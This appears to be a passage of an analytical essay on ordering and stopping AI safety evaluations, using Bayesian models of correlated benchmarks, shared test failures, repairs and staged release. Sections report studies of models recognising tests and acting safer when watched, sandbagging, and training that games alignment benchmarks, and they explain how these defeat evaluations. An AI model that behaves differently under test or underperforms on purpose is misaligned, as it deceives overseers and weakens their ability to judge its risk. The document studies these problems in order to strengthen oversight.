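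Suppose a company decides separately whether to offer a model's cyber and biology abilities. Offering the cyber abilities is worth 1 − 10p, where p is the probability that they are dangerous. Offering the biology abilities is worth 20(1 − 10q), where q is the probability that they are dangerous. Leaving either out is worth nothing. The company believes that p is 10% and q is 25%, and the two dangers are independent. It has one free test for each, and both tests have a squared volatility of 1.

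| Time until the decision | Expected payoff, cyber test only | Expected payoff, biology test only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.65 |

The cyber belief starts right at the 10% limit, so even a short test is likely to help with that decision. The biology belief has to fall from 25% to below 10% before it changes the decision, which is unlikely in a short time but quite possible in a longer one. A company with one unit of time that spends the first quarter on cyber can expect at most 1.37, however it uses the rest. The best first test therefore depends on the deadline, even though the tests, beliefs and payoffs are the same in both rows. With two hypotheses and free tests, a deadline never had this effect in the diffusion limit.

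This counterexample shows that separation doesn't hold in general when there are several dangers, though it can hold in special cases. One is when a test spreads the belief at least as much as every other test in all directions. That test is best whatever the payoffs, because the value function never curves downwards in any direction. A broad suite that beats the alternatives on biology, cyber and autonomy at once would qualify. A biology test and a cyber test can't be ranked this way, because neither gives information about the other's danger. Separation also held for decisive tests of separate dangers, since cost and failure rate alone could determine their order.

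The problem arises when the payoff varies in more than one direction, however many hypotheses there are. The model with normal beliefs has infinitely many hypotheses, but its payoff varies in only one direction. Liang and colleagues note that choosing the best of three or more options falls outside their framework because the payoff then varies in more than one. A developer might come close to a single sum if it judged a model by its total expected harm, but not if it set a separate limit for each danger, as in OpenAI's framework.

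### How strongly scores correlate

A developer can estimate the correlations in Σ for a new model from the scores of earlier models. Capability scores tend to rise together. The research group Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it compares. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce such correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies it to 156 models on 10 benchmarks and finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which uses a more recent set of frontier models, the first component explains 79%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five older benchmarks. Even so, the correlation between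 two benchmarks in that study, one for coding and one for difficult general knowledge, is only 0.04.

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single index of general capability. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an earlier analysis of the index's data, reports that the first component explains only about half of the variance. A weaker second component mostly picks out Anthropic's Claude models, which did well on agentic tasks but less well on vision and advanced maths. The analysis discusses whether general capability is one deep ability or the result of developers working on everything at once. If it results from developers working on everything, a developer that trains a model heavily in one field could break the correlations that the developer is relying on.

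If one general ability raises every score and the rest of each score is independent, no partial correlation is negative. This satisfies the first condition for three or more abilities, so separation would hold for a decision that depends on one weighted sum of capabilities.

Safety scores are less uniform. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explains 47% of the variance in scores, and three explain 77%. The three roughly correspond to how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with a benchmark that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model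 can therefore raise its HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores by refusing more requests of all kinds.

The theorem can still apply when correlations are this negative. With correlations of 0.89, −0.7 and −0.7, the three benchmarks satisfy the condition on the rows of Σ⁻¹ if their variances are equal, but they might not if the variances differ.

Other studies find weaker links between safety benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks across 18 models, and an exploratory analysis of the scores gives no clear evidence of a common safety factor. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Even safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing were often weakly correlated. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were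 more strongly related to capability scores than to one another.

### What a second test adds

Suppose two scores measure a shared ability equally well and the rest of each score varies independently. If their correlation is ρ, the first score removes a fraction ρ of the original variance in the developer's belief about the shared ability, and the second removes a further ρ(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). At a correlation of 0.89, the first removes 89% and the second only another 5 percentage points. At 0.73, the first removes 73% and the second another 11 points.

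The second test is more useful if it measures something that matters in its own right. Once the developer knows the first score, 21% of the variance in the second remains unexplained at a correlation of 0.89, 47% at 0.73 and 95% at 0.22. A developer short of time could reasonably skip a second benchmark of refusals, but it would lose a lot of information by treating one agent-safety benchmark as a substitute for another.

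These calculations depend on which models the developer compares. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates correlations, because a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Suppose a shared ability gives two scores a correlation of 0.79. Among recent models that vary only half as much in that ability, the correlation falls to about 0.48, even though the tests are the same. The smaller figure is more relevant to a developer comparing a new model with its immediate predecessors.

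*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how much of a correlation can come from differences between groups. Across 100 combinations of 10 models and 10 languages, accuracy on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.84 with a cultural sensitivity score. After the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, that correlation fell to 0.23. The same adjustment changed the correlation between accuracy and attack success rate from −0.47 to −0.03.

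None of these figures measures how often two tests make the same mistake about one model. Two tests with independent errors will have a high correlation across models if strong models do well on both and weak models do badly on both. Even tests with a low correlation may both miss a danger in the model the developer is about to release. A developer that used the 0.89 correlation between refusal benchmarks as an estimate of shared error would be mistaking a real similarity between abilities for a fault in the tests.

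Some of the correlation between scores may still come from how the tests are scored. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly pairs of benchmarks were related from whether they shared a subject and whether they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for sharing a subject. Two safety benchmarks graded by a language model may therefore agree partly because of how they are graded.

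## What if a dangerous model can pass every test for the same reason?

Correlated abilities make a developer's tests more informative, but shared failures make them less informative. A shared failure is a cause, such as weak prompting or the model recognising a test, that makes many evaluations miss the same danger. If a shared failure is possible, clean results are weaker evidence than their likelihood ratios imply, and perhaps no number of them would justify release.

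### A floor under the risk

Suppose a safe model always gives clean results. A dangerous model evades every test with probability q, and otherwise each test misses it with probability m, independently of the others. Evasion in this sense doesn't have to be deliberate. A dangerous model also evades the tests if nobody finds the prompts that bring out its ability. After n clean results, the developer should multiply the odds of danger by

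q + (1 − q)mⁿ

Additional clean results shrink the second term towards zero but do not change the first. The table shows the probability that the model is dangerous, starting from even odds and with m = 0.6.

| Clean results | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.7% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| 6 | 4.5% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

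Suppose a developer will stop testing once the risk is below 5%. If it assumes q is zero, it stops after six clean results, when it calculates a risk of 4.5%. If q is really 0.1, the risk is 12.4% and the developer should not have stopped. It could never have met the 5% limit, because no number of clean results brings the risk below 9.1%. The developer cannot detect the mistake from the results, since an evading model produces the same results as a safe one.

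Starting from even odds, a developer can get the probability that the model is dangerous down to 5% only if q is below about 5.3%. Reaching the 99.9% confidence used in the examples of Chernoff's method would require q to be below about 0.1%. That method works best in long campaigns with very high stakes, where a small chance of shared failure also does the most damage. If the tests are independent, a developer can meet a standard ten times as strict by running a few more of them, but if they can share a failure, it also has to reduce q, which more tests of the same kind won't do.

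A statistician could make the results independent again by treating "dangerous and evading" as a third hypothesis. But Araman and Caldentey's theorem covers only two hypotheses, so it would no longer apply. Chernoff's method would also fail, because none of the developer's current tests can tell an evading model from a safe one. The divergence between those two hypotheses is therefore zero for every test, and evidence that separates them never builds up. Reordering the tests can't fix this, so the developer has to add a different kind of test.

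### Repeating a proof test

A shared failure can also change which test should come first. In the earlier example with two tests of equal variance, a developer with cheap tests did best to start with the proof test and repeat it after a failure. That plan depended on the second attempt having a fresh chance of success, but if one faulty prompt causes all the proof test's failures, a repeat will always fail too.

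| Plan | Expected loss if repeats are independent | Expected loss if repeats fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Proof test, repeated after a failure | 0.18 + 1.8c | 0.30 + 1.8c |
| Proof test, then the symmetric test after a failure | 0.20 + 1.8c | 0.20 + 1.8c |
| Symmetric test, then the proof test if the result points to safety | 0.20 + 1.5c | 0.20 + 1.5c |

With shared failures, the two plans that use both tests have the same error rate, but starting with the symmetric test takes fewer tests on average. The symmetric test should therefore come first whenever testing is worth its cost, even when that cost is below the earlier limit of 1/15.

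This can happen even if the failures are only partly shared. Suppose the proof test still misses 60% of dangerous models on a first attempt, but it misses the same 20% every time and has an even chance of missing each of the others on each attempt. Repeating the proof test then gives an error rate of 0.20, so the symmetric test is again the better start at any cost above zero. This assumes that whatever hides the ability from the proof test doesn't also affect the symmetric test, which a developer can't take for granted if it runs both tests with the same prompts and software.

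### Testing the tests

A developer can also check whether its evaluations work. It can train a known ability into a copy of the model and see whether the evaluations find it, ask a specialist team to try harder to bring out the model's abilities, or look for signs that the model recognises tests. Finding a planted ability makes the original model's clean results more believable, though it provides no evidence about whether that model is dangerous.

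Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its testing is broken and would miss any danger, so q is 0.1. A check with a planted ability always succeeds if the testing is sound, and 20% of the time if it is broken. As before, the developer starts from even odds, m is 0.6 and release is worth 1 − 10p.

After six clean results, the risk is 12.4% and the developer should withhold the model. A seventh clean result would lower the risk only to 11.1%, still above the 10% limit for release, so one more danger test is worth nothing. Even an unlimited number of free danger tests would be worth only about 0.09 per model, while the single check is worth about 0.32. If the check succeeds, the risk falls to 6.3% and the developer can release the model. If it fails, the clean results are no evidence of safety and the risk goes back to 50%.

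The value of the check depends on how many danger tests the developer also runs. The table gives the payoff per model at the start of testing, excluding the cost of the tests.

| Danger tests planned | Payoff without the check | Payoff with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

With only four danger tests, the check is useless, because even four clean results from sound testing leave the risk at 11.5%. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how long testing will last before it can tell whether the check is worth running, so shared failure is another reason separation fails.

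If the developer can repair its testing after a failed check and start again, the check is worth more than the table shows. It is then usually better to run the check early, before collecting results that a failure would make worthless.

A check of this kind covers only the failures that it reproduces. Planting an ability in a copy of a model is a good way to find weak prompts or a faulty grader, but the copy may not hide that ability the way another model might. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder exercise on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed during evaluation, and a blue team had to work out which. The others were decoys that kept their full performance but were meant to confuse the blue team. Without decoys, a method that flagged every model would look perfect.

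### How often models recognise tests

There is good evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports UK AI Security Institute figures for two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the rate at which the models mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer that counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

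A model recognising a test matters only if it changes the result. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 313 forbidden requests, combined with a simple attack meant to get round safeguards, to 17 models with between half a billion and 671 billion parameters. In one condition, they gave the models no information about testing. In another, they used the instructions to tell the models that they were under formal evaluation and explain how it worked, but did not tell them to behave more safely. A separate language model checked the models' reasoning for signs that they had recognised the test.

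| Model | Safe replies, no information | Safe replies, told of the test | Recognised the test when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% | 74% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 40% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 10% | 1% |

Given the same requests, Mistral Large would look very unsafe in one condition and fairly safe in the other. These models are now old, and developers don't normally announce a test so openly. But QwQ-32B recognised 12% of tests without any cues, and its rate of safe replies rose from 9% to 43% when its instructions gave some background on safety testing and encouraged it to consider whether it was being assessed.

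Fan and colleagues don't assume that the models set out to deceive. A model may have learned from human examples, such as students guessing what an examiner wants, that people behave differently under assessment. The motive doesn't affect the developer's calculation, because a safety score that rises only during tests is misleading regardless. They also point out that a model can perform below its best on an ability test but rarely above it, while on a safety test it will tend to look safer than it is. A model that recognises either kind of test is therefore more likely to produce a clean result.

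Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give stronger evidence of cause and effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who changed how readily a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested.

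### Does silence mean the model hasn't noticed?

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They used a probe, a simple formula that classifies a prompt from the model's internal activity. Given one prompt from a test and one from a real conversation, the best probe for each model scored the test prompt as more test-like more than 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Yet when GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 replies from each model, at least 93.9% of them showed no sign of test awareness.

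The probe scores also did little to predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction in the model's internal activity. Models may often notice tests without mentioning them, or the probe may pick up differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which needn't affect behaviour. Pushing the internal activity towards the test-like end of the probe's scale did make three of the models mention tests more, so the signal has some connection with what they write.

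Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had stated so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. More tests would have added little if the model was likely to recognise those too.

### Abilities that the tests don't bring out

Tests can share a flaw even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. A developer usually runs many evaluations with the same software, prompt writers and limit on how much text the model can produce. If that set-up is too weak to reveal a dangerous ability, every evaluation can miss it.

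*Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better support. It cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed measured ability much more than differences between model versions did. A developer that tested a new model and its predecessor with the same weak set-up could therefore underestimate the new model's ability by more than the improvement between the two.

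*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tries to reduce the gap with simple methods. It lets models produce more text, continue from a condensed record of their earlier work and submit answers repeatedly. The paper describes its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate methods might bring out more capability. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, extra computing power helped little. The models may have lacked the knowledge, but it could also be that the software didn't suit the task or that the grader couldn't distinguish good answers from better ones. A developer can raise the computing budget until scores stop rising, but this rules out only one of the possible shared causes.

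A dangerous model could also pass every test because the tests share a format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studies how multiple-choice questions and the software around a model affect measured safety. It predicts that relying on multiple-choice questions would misjudge the risk from a model's knowledge of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It describes tests of dangerous knowledge and deception as the most urgent extension of its work. If that prediction is right, ten multiple-choice tests on a dangerous subject could all be wrong in the same direction.

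### Leaked questions and practised answers

Leaked questions usually make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, because it can succeed by remembering the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that 64 of the tasks in HCAST, a suite built by METR, have public solutions. These are about 34% of the suite, but it is unclear how many are among the 97 tasks that METR used in its benchmark of long tasks. When a developer is testing for dangerous abilities, such leaks mainly cause false alarms, which waste time but don't lead to the release of a dangerous model.

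With tests of behaviour, the error goes the other way. A model that has seen the questions, or many like them, may have learned to give the approved answers without behaving any better elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report. If it did, a developer would learn very little from more benchmarks of the same style. It would learn much more from new tests that nobody had used in training, at least until developers started to train on those too.

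### Reasons to expect a small q

These studies show that shared failures happen, but none measures q, the chance that a dangerous model evades every test in a campaign. q can be small even when the model often recognises individual tests. Suppose a dangerous model recognises each test 45.5% of the time, independently of the others, and always passes the tests it recognises. The chance that it recognises all six tests in a campaign is only 0.9%. Each test's miss rate rises from 60% to about 78%, so the developer can still bring the risk below 5%, but needs 12 clean results instead of six.

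This calculation makes a generous assumption of independence. If some tests are easy to recognise and others hard, a few realistic tests could be more informative than dozens of artificial ones. If some models recognise nearly every test and others almost none, q is close to the share of dangerous models in the first group. A developer could tell these cases apart by recording which tests each model recognises, but not from an average recognition rate.

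Recognising a test also sometimes has little effect on a model's behaviour. In one condition of the *Evaluation Faking* experiments, DeepSeek-R1 had a record of its five most recent evaluations and recognised 92% of the tests, but gave safe replies only 7% of the time. With such a record, Mistral Large recognised 97% of the tests and gave safe replies 92% of the time. When its instructions also included a false statement that it was not being evaluated, it recognised only 6% of the tests but still gave safe replies 72% of the time. Much of its caution may have come from copying the refusals in its record.

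Test awareness may not be a single trait. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found at least three weakly linked traits. Of 15 correlations between its measures, only one was significant. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that the effect on behaviour depends on the kind of test the model thinks it is taking, and that a model is more likely to comply when it thinks its capabilities are being tested. That compliance could help a developer measure a dangerous ability. Because the effect varies by test, the same cause is also less likely to spoil every test in a varied set. However, a model that passes one check for test awareness could still fail another.

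Deliberate underperformance may be less of a worry for now. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that current models are unlikely to evade basic monitoring, though it adds that confidence in this monitoring is weakening. Such monitoring often relies on a model's written reasoning, and the drop in unprompted mentions between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is a reason to be careful with it.

These findings should not reassure a developer that wants a risk of 0.1%, because none of the studies comes close to showing that q is that small. A developer that only needs a risk below 10% can tolerate a much larger q.

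### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes. It rates unnoticed severe misalignment as "very unlikely" based on four claims that are each weaker on their own, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderately strong arguments can add up to a very strong one, but only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic presumably judged its earlier models partly by assessments like those it used for the current ones, so a flaw in its methods could weaken two of the four arguments.

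Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods would give much the same reassuring results at a higher risk, those results have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's belief.

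The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results. METR also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more.

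Part of METR's confidence in March came from weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without major incidents. This evidence is valuable because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test should eventually misbehave visibly in ordinary use. But the evidence is available only after release, and a model that misbehaves only in rare, high-stakes situations could also behave well through weeks of ordinary use.

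METR agreed in October mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and that reason will also weaken as models improve. The tests developers use to measure those abilities can fail together too, since weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance would make a capable model look limited.

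## How can tests be scheduled when the two decisions must be made together?

Large single results, unequal costs, several dangers and shared failures can each make the best next test depend on when testing will stop. A developer then has to choose the test order and the stopping rule together. If there are only a few tests, it can do this exactly by filling in a table backward from the last test. If there are many to choose from, it has to use a shortcut or learn a schedule from simulated test campaigns.

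### An exact schedule for three tests

Suppose a developer can run each of three tests once. A quick task suite costs 0.01 and detects half of dangerous models. An expert trial costs 0.13 and detects 80% of them, independently of the suite. Neither raises false alarms. The third test, the earlier check with a planted ability, costs 0.02. As before, there is a 10% chance that the testing is broken, in which case the suite and the trial find nothing and the check succeeds 20% of the time instead of always. The developer again starts by believing there is a 25% chance that the model is dangerous, and release is worth 1 − 10p.

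The developer can find the best schedule in six steps:

1. List the possible truths. Here there are four, because the model is safe or dangerous and the testing is sound or broken.
2. Give each a probability. If the two questions are independent, these are 67.5% (safe, sound), 7.5% (safe, broken), 22.5% (dangerous, sound) and 2.5% (dangerous, broken).
3. Write down each test's cost and the probability of each result under each truth.
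4. For every possible set of results, update the four probabilities and work out the payoff from deciding at once.
5. Start with the sets that leave no test to run, then move to those that leave one, then two. For each set, record the best option and its value.
6. Run the best first test, look up the result in the table and do what it recommends.

The table shows the sets of results that the developer meets if nothing goes wrong. The values include the cost of all later tests.

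| Results so far | Risk | Decide now | Suite next | Check next | Trial next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0 | 0.310 | 0.308 | 0.289 |
| Clean suite | 15.5% | 0 | – | 0.360 | 0.351 |
| Clean suite, successful check | 14.6% | 0 | – | – | 0.418 |
| All three passed | 3.8% | 0.617 | – | – | – |

The developer should run the suite, then the check, then the trial, and release the model if it gets through all three. An alarm or a failed check ends testing. The check comes before the trial because a failed check saves the developer from paying for an expensive trial that would find nothing.

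The choice of second test depends on the deadline. If there is time for only two tests and the suite comes back clean, the developer should run the trial next. A successful check would leave the risk at 14.6%, too high for release, so the check is useful only if the trial follows it.

The order of past results doesn't affect the belief, so the developer needs one table entry for each set of results. Each test is clean, failed or not yet run, so n tests need 3ⁿ entries. Ten tests need 59,049 entries, which a laptop can handle easily, but twenty need about 3.5 billion. Extra hypotheses add much less work, so the developer has little reason to leave out shared failure.

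### Shortcuts for longer menus

One-step lookahead ignores later tests, so a developer using it here would withhold the model without running any. Neither the suite nor the check could justify release on its own, and the trial's benefit of 0.12 would be less than its cost of 0.13.

This kind of rule is optimal in some problems. *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes one where a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps only the best prize. If the prizes are independent, she can give each box an index, which is the value of a prize in hand that would make her indifferent between stopping and paying to open that box. She keeps opening the box with the highest index until her best prize is worth at least as much as every remaining index.

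*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to options whose values are related. Its method stops when no option's expected improvement is worth its cost, and the paper proves that on average this does no worse than stopping after the first evaluation. This guarantee is of little use to a safety developer, because a developer that withheld every model untested would also do no worse than one that stopped at once, yet would earn nothing. Test results also differ from prizes in having no value by themselves.

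Two-step lookahead finds the best schedule here. It fails when a decision needs more than two further results, as in the earlier example where the risk stayed above 10% even after four clean danger tests.

The volatility rule, adjusted for cost, picks the test that most increases the variance of the belief per unit of cost. It does not need the payoffs, but it undervalues the check. Before any other result, the check provides no information about whether the model is dangerous, so it adds no variance to the belief. The rule therefore puts the suite first and the trial second. If both results are clean, the risk is 6%, and a developer that releases below 10% would stop without running the check.

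| Method | Inputs | Work with ten tests | Payoff in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | Probabilities, costs, payoffs | 59,049 sets of results | 0.310 |
| Two-step lookahead | Probabilities, costs, payoffs | Up to 360 pairs of results per decision | 0.310 |
| Variance per unit of cost, release below 10% | Probabilities, costs, release threshold | Up to 20 results per decision | 0.197 |
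| One-step lookahead | Probabilities, costs, payoffs | Up to 20 results per decision | 0 |

Most of the loss under the volatility rule comes from stopping too soon. If the developer kept the same order but also ran the check, it would earn 0.301, almost as much as with the best schedule. This fits Araman and Caldentey's simulations, in which a belief-dependent version of the rule lost little on average. A developer with too many tests for an exact table could use the volatility rule to order the tests, then use lookahead to decide whether to stop.

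### Learning a schedule from simulations

Cheng and Huan replace the table with two neural networks, one that picks the next experiment from the results so far and one that estimates the value of continuing. They prove that, for any fixed way of choosing experiments, it is best to stop exactly when the value of deciding now is at least the expected value of continuing.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the experiments are well chosen. If the first network chooses poor experiments, continuing is worth little, and the best response is to stop early. Training can then get stuck, because the simulated campaigns end so quickly that the first network isn't trained to choose the later experiments that could have made continuing worthwhile.

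Cheng and Huan address this with a curriculum. Early in training, they override most decisions to stop, so that the networks train on long campaigns. They then enforce those decisions increasingly often, reaching nearly all of them in the last 30 rounds.

They tried this on three problems. The reward was the information gained, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final and initial beliefs, minus the cost of the experiments. In the first problem, which is simple enough to solve exactly, an experimenter estimates an unknown number from noisy measurements and chooses the strength of each one.

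| Cost of a measurement | Net reward after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.89 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 0.50 | 1.70 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

In this problem, the cost determines when to stop, but the strongest measurement is always best. The two decisions can therefore be made separately, and the problem tests only whether the networks can find a known answer. They came close in the cases Cheng and Huan tried. At a cost of 0.25, networks trained without the curriculum tended to stop measuring too early, though this hardly affected the reward.

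In the second problem, the results affect when to stop. With a cost of 0.5 and at most three measurements, the policies from both kinds of training stopped after about one measurement. A fixed rule that stopped once the reward reached 1.6 took about two measurements and did worse.

The gain was largest on the third problem, in which a moving sensor searches for the source of a pollutant. The sensor can take up to four measurements, and each move limits where it can go next. When each measurement subtracted 0.5 from the reward, ordinary training produced a policy that stopped after 2.4 measurements on average. With the curriculum, the average was just over 3 and the reward was substantially higher. In one simulated search, the ordinary policy took two measurements and gained 0.436 units of information, for a net reward of −0.564. The curriculum policy took three and gained 3.698 units, for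 a net reward of 2.198.

The advantage did not hold in every case. At a cost of 0.8, the two policies stopped at different times but earned similar rewards, and they performed about equally well when the cost depended on how far the sensor moved. The curriculum also had to be gradual, because training in the sensor problem became unstable or settled on a worse policy when Cheng and Huan began enforcing stops too quickly.

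A developer could use the same method but optimize for the value of its release decision instead of information gained. The developer would need a simulator that produces realistic test results, including shared failures. If testing never broke in the simulator, the network would not learn to run the check with a planted ability. For ten tests, the exact table is the better choice because an outside reviewer can inspect every entry.

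### Repairing a model and testing it again

In classical Bayesian sequential design, testing ends with a decision about something that hasn't changed during the tests. A developer that finds a danger in an AI model can also try to repair the model and test it again.

Suppose a proof test has confirmed that a model is dangerous. A repair removes the danger with probability 0.5, hides it from that test with probability 0.3, and does nothing with probability 0.2. The test finds an unhidden danger 40% of the time, so a rerun after the repair is clean with probability 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The probability that the rerun is clean and the model is still dangerous is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42. A clean rerun therefore lowers the risk only from 50% to 0.42 / 0.92, or 45.7%.

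Now suppose the developer has new tests that each find a remaining danger 40% of the time, whether or not the repair hid it from the original test.

| Clean results after the repair | Risk with the same test | Risk with fresh tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 38.7% | 7.2% |
| No limit | 37.5% | 0% |

One clean fresh test is worth as much as an unlimited number of clean reruns, so the developer has a reason to hold back some good tests from the people making the repair. But tests held back can't help find the danger. How many to hold back depends on how likely a repair is, so the developer has to plan the first round of testing with the second in mind.

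Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied retesting after a repair to software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The tester wanted to be 99% sure that the software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. With a uniform prior, this requires 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. After a failure and a repair, the proposal was to treat the software as new and repeat the test.

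Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the software as a whole is less reliable. The repaired software should have to pass another 5,635 demands if the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, but only another 2,033 if it comes on the 4,602nd.

They prefer a requirement based on the chance of future failures. Even after 4,602 clean demands, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 is 17.8%. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand of the test, it has to pass 8,681 more to get back to 17.8%. Under this requirement, the second test is always longer than the first.

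The order of the demands also affects when the tester can stop. In the reactor case it was convenient to run the demands in batches, one type of accident at a time. A tester who does this has to finish the whole set and can't stop at the first failure, because that failure might have come much later in a random order.

Littlewood and Wright give no credit for a successful repair, but they also assume that a repair never makes the software worse, which they admit is not cautious enough. This assumption is also a concern for AI developers, since further training may change much more than the behaviour it is meant to fix.

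Software firms face a less dangerous version of this problem. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a 1988 rule by Dalal and Mallows. Each remaining bug has a chance μ of turning up on a given day of testing, and finding it before release saves c. With R bugs left, another day of testing saves about cμR. If a day of testing costs f, the firm should stop once R falls to f/(cμ).

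In the worked example, finding a bug early saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing, and μ is about 0.019. The rule ends testing after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and about 261 left. If finding a bug early saved five times as much, testing would last about 160 days and leave about 50 bugs.

This rule suits faults that a firm can fix later at a known cost. A severe danger in an AI model may cause harm before anyone can fix it, so the developer can't count it as just another bug. The rule also assumes that repairs work, although fixing one bug often creates others. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, call the assumption that code stays frozen during testing "usually unwarranted". They tried a method that allows for code changes on a large system, and plotted the running benefit of testing and the estimated time still needed.

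### Releasing in stages

A developer can also learn by releasing a model to a few users first. Suppose one clean result has lowered the risk that the model is dangerous to 1 in 7 (about 14%), which is still too high for full release to be worthwhile. The developer releases the model to 5% of its users. If the model is dangerous, the developer has a 60% chance of noticing in time to withdraw it. If the developer notices no danger, it releases the model to everyone.

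If value and harm are both proportional to the number of users, the first stage has an expected payoff of −0.02. But a clean first stage lowers the risk to 6.25%, which makes full release worthwhile. The whole plan has an expected payoff of 0.30, compared with 0 for withholding the model.

The plan is better than withholding the model only if a dangerous model would do less than 44% as much harm in the first stage as in a full release. If the danger is bad advice to individual users, a first stage with 5% of users might cause 5% of the harm. If the danger is help with a biological weapon, one user could be enough to cause nearly all of it.

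*Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2025) studies a buyer who can choose a familiar product or try a new one and later exchange it for a fee. The option to exchange leads her to investigate less before the first choice. With a low fee she makes that choice sooner, and with a high fee she is more inclined to take the familiar product. For an AI developer, the familiar product would be the model it already offers. Being able to withdraw the new model can justify shorter testing, but only if withdrawal works, and a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

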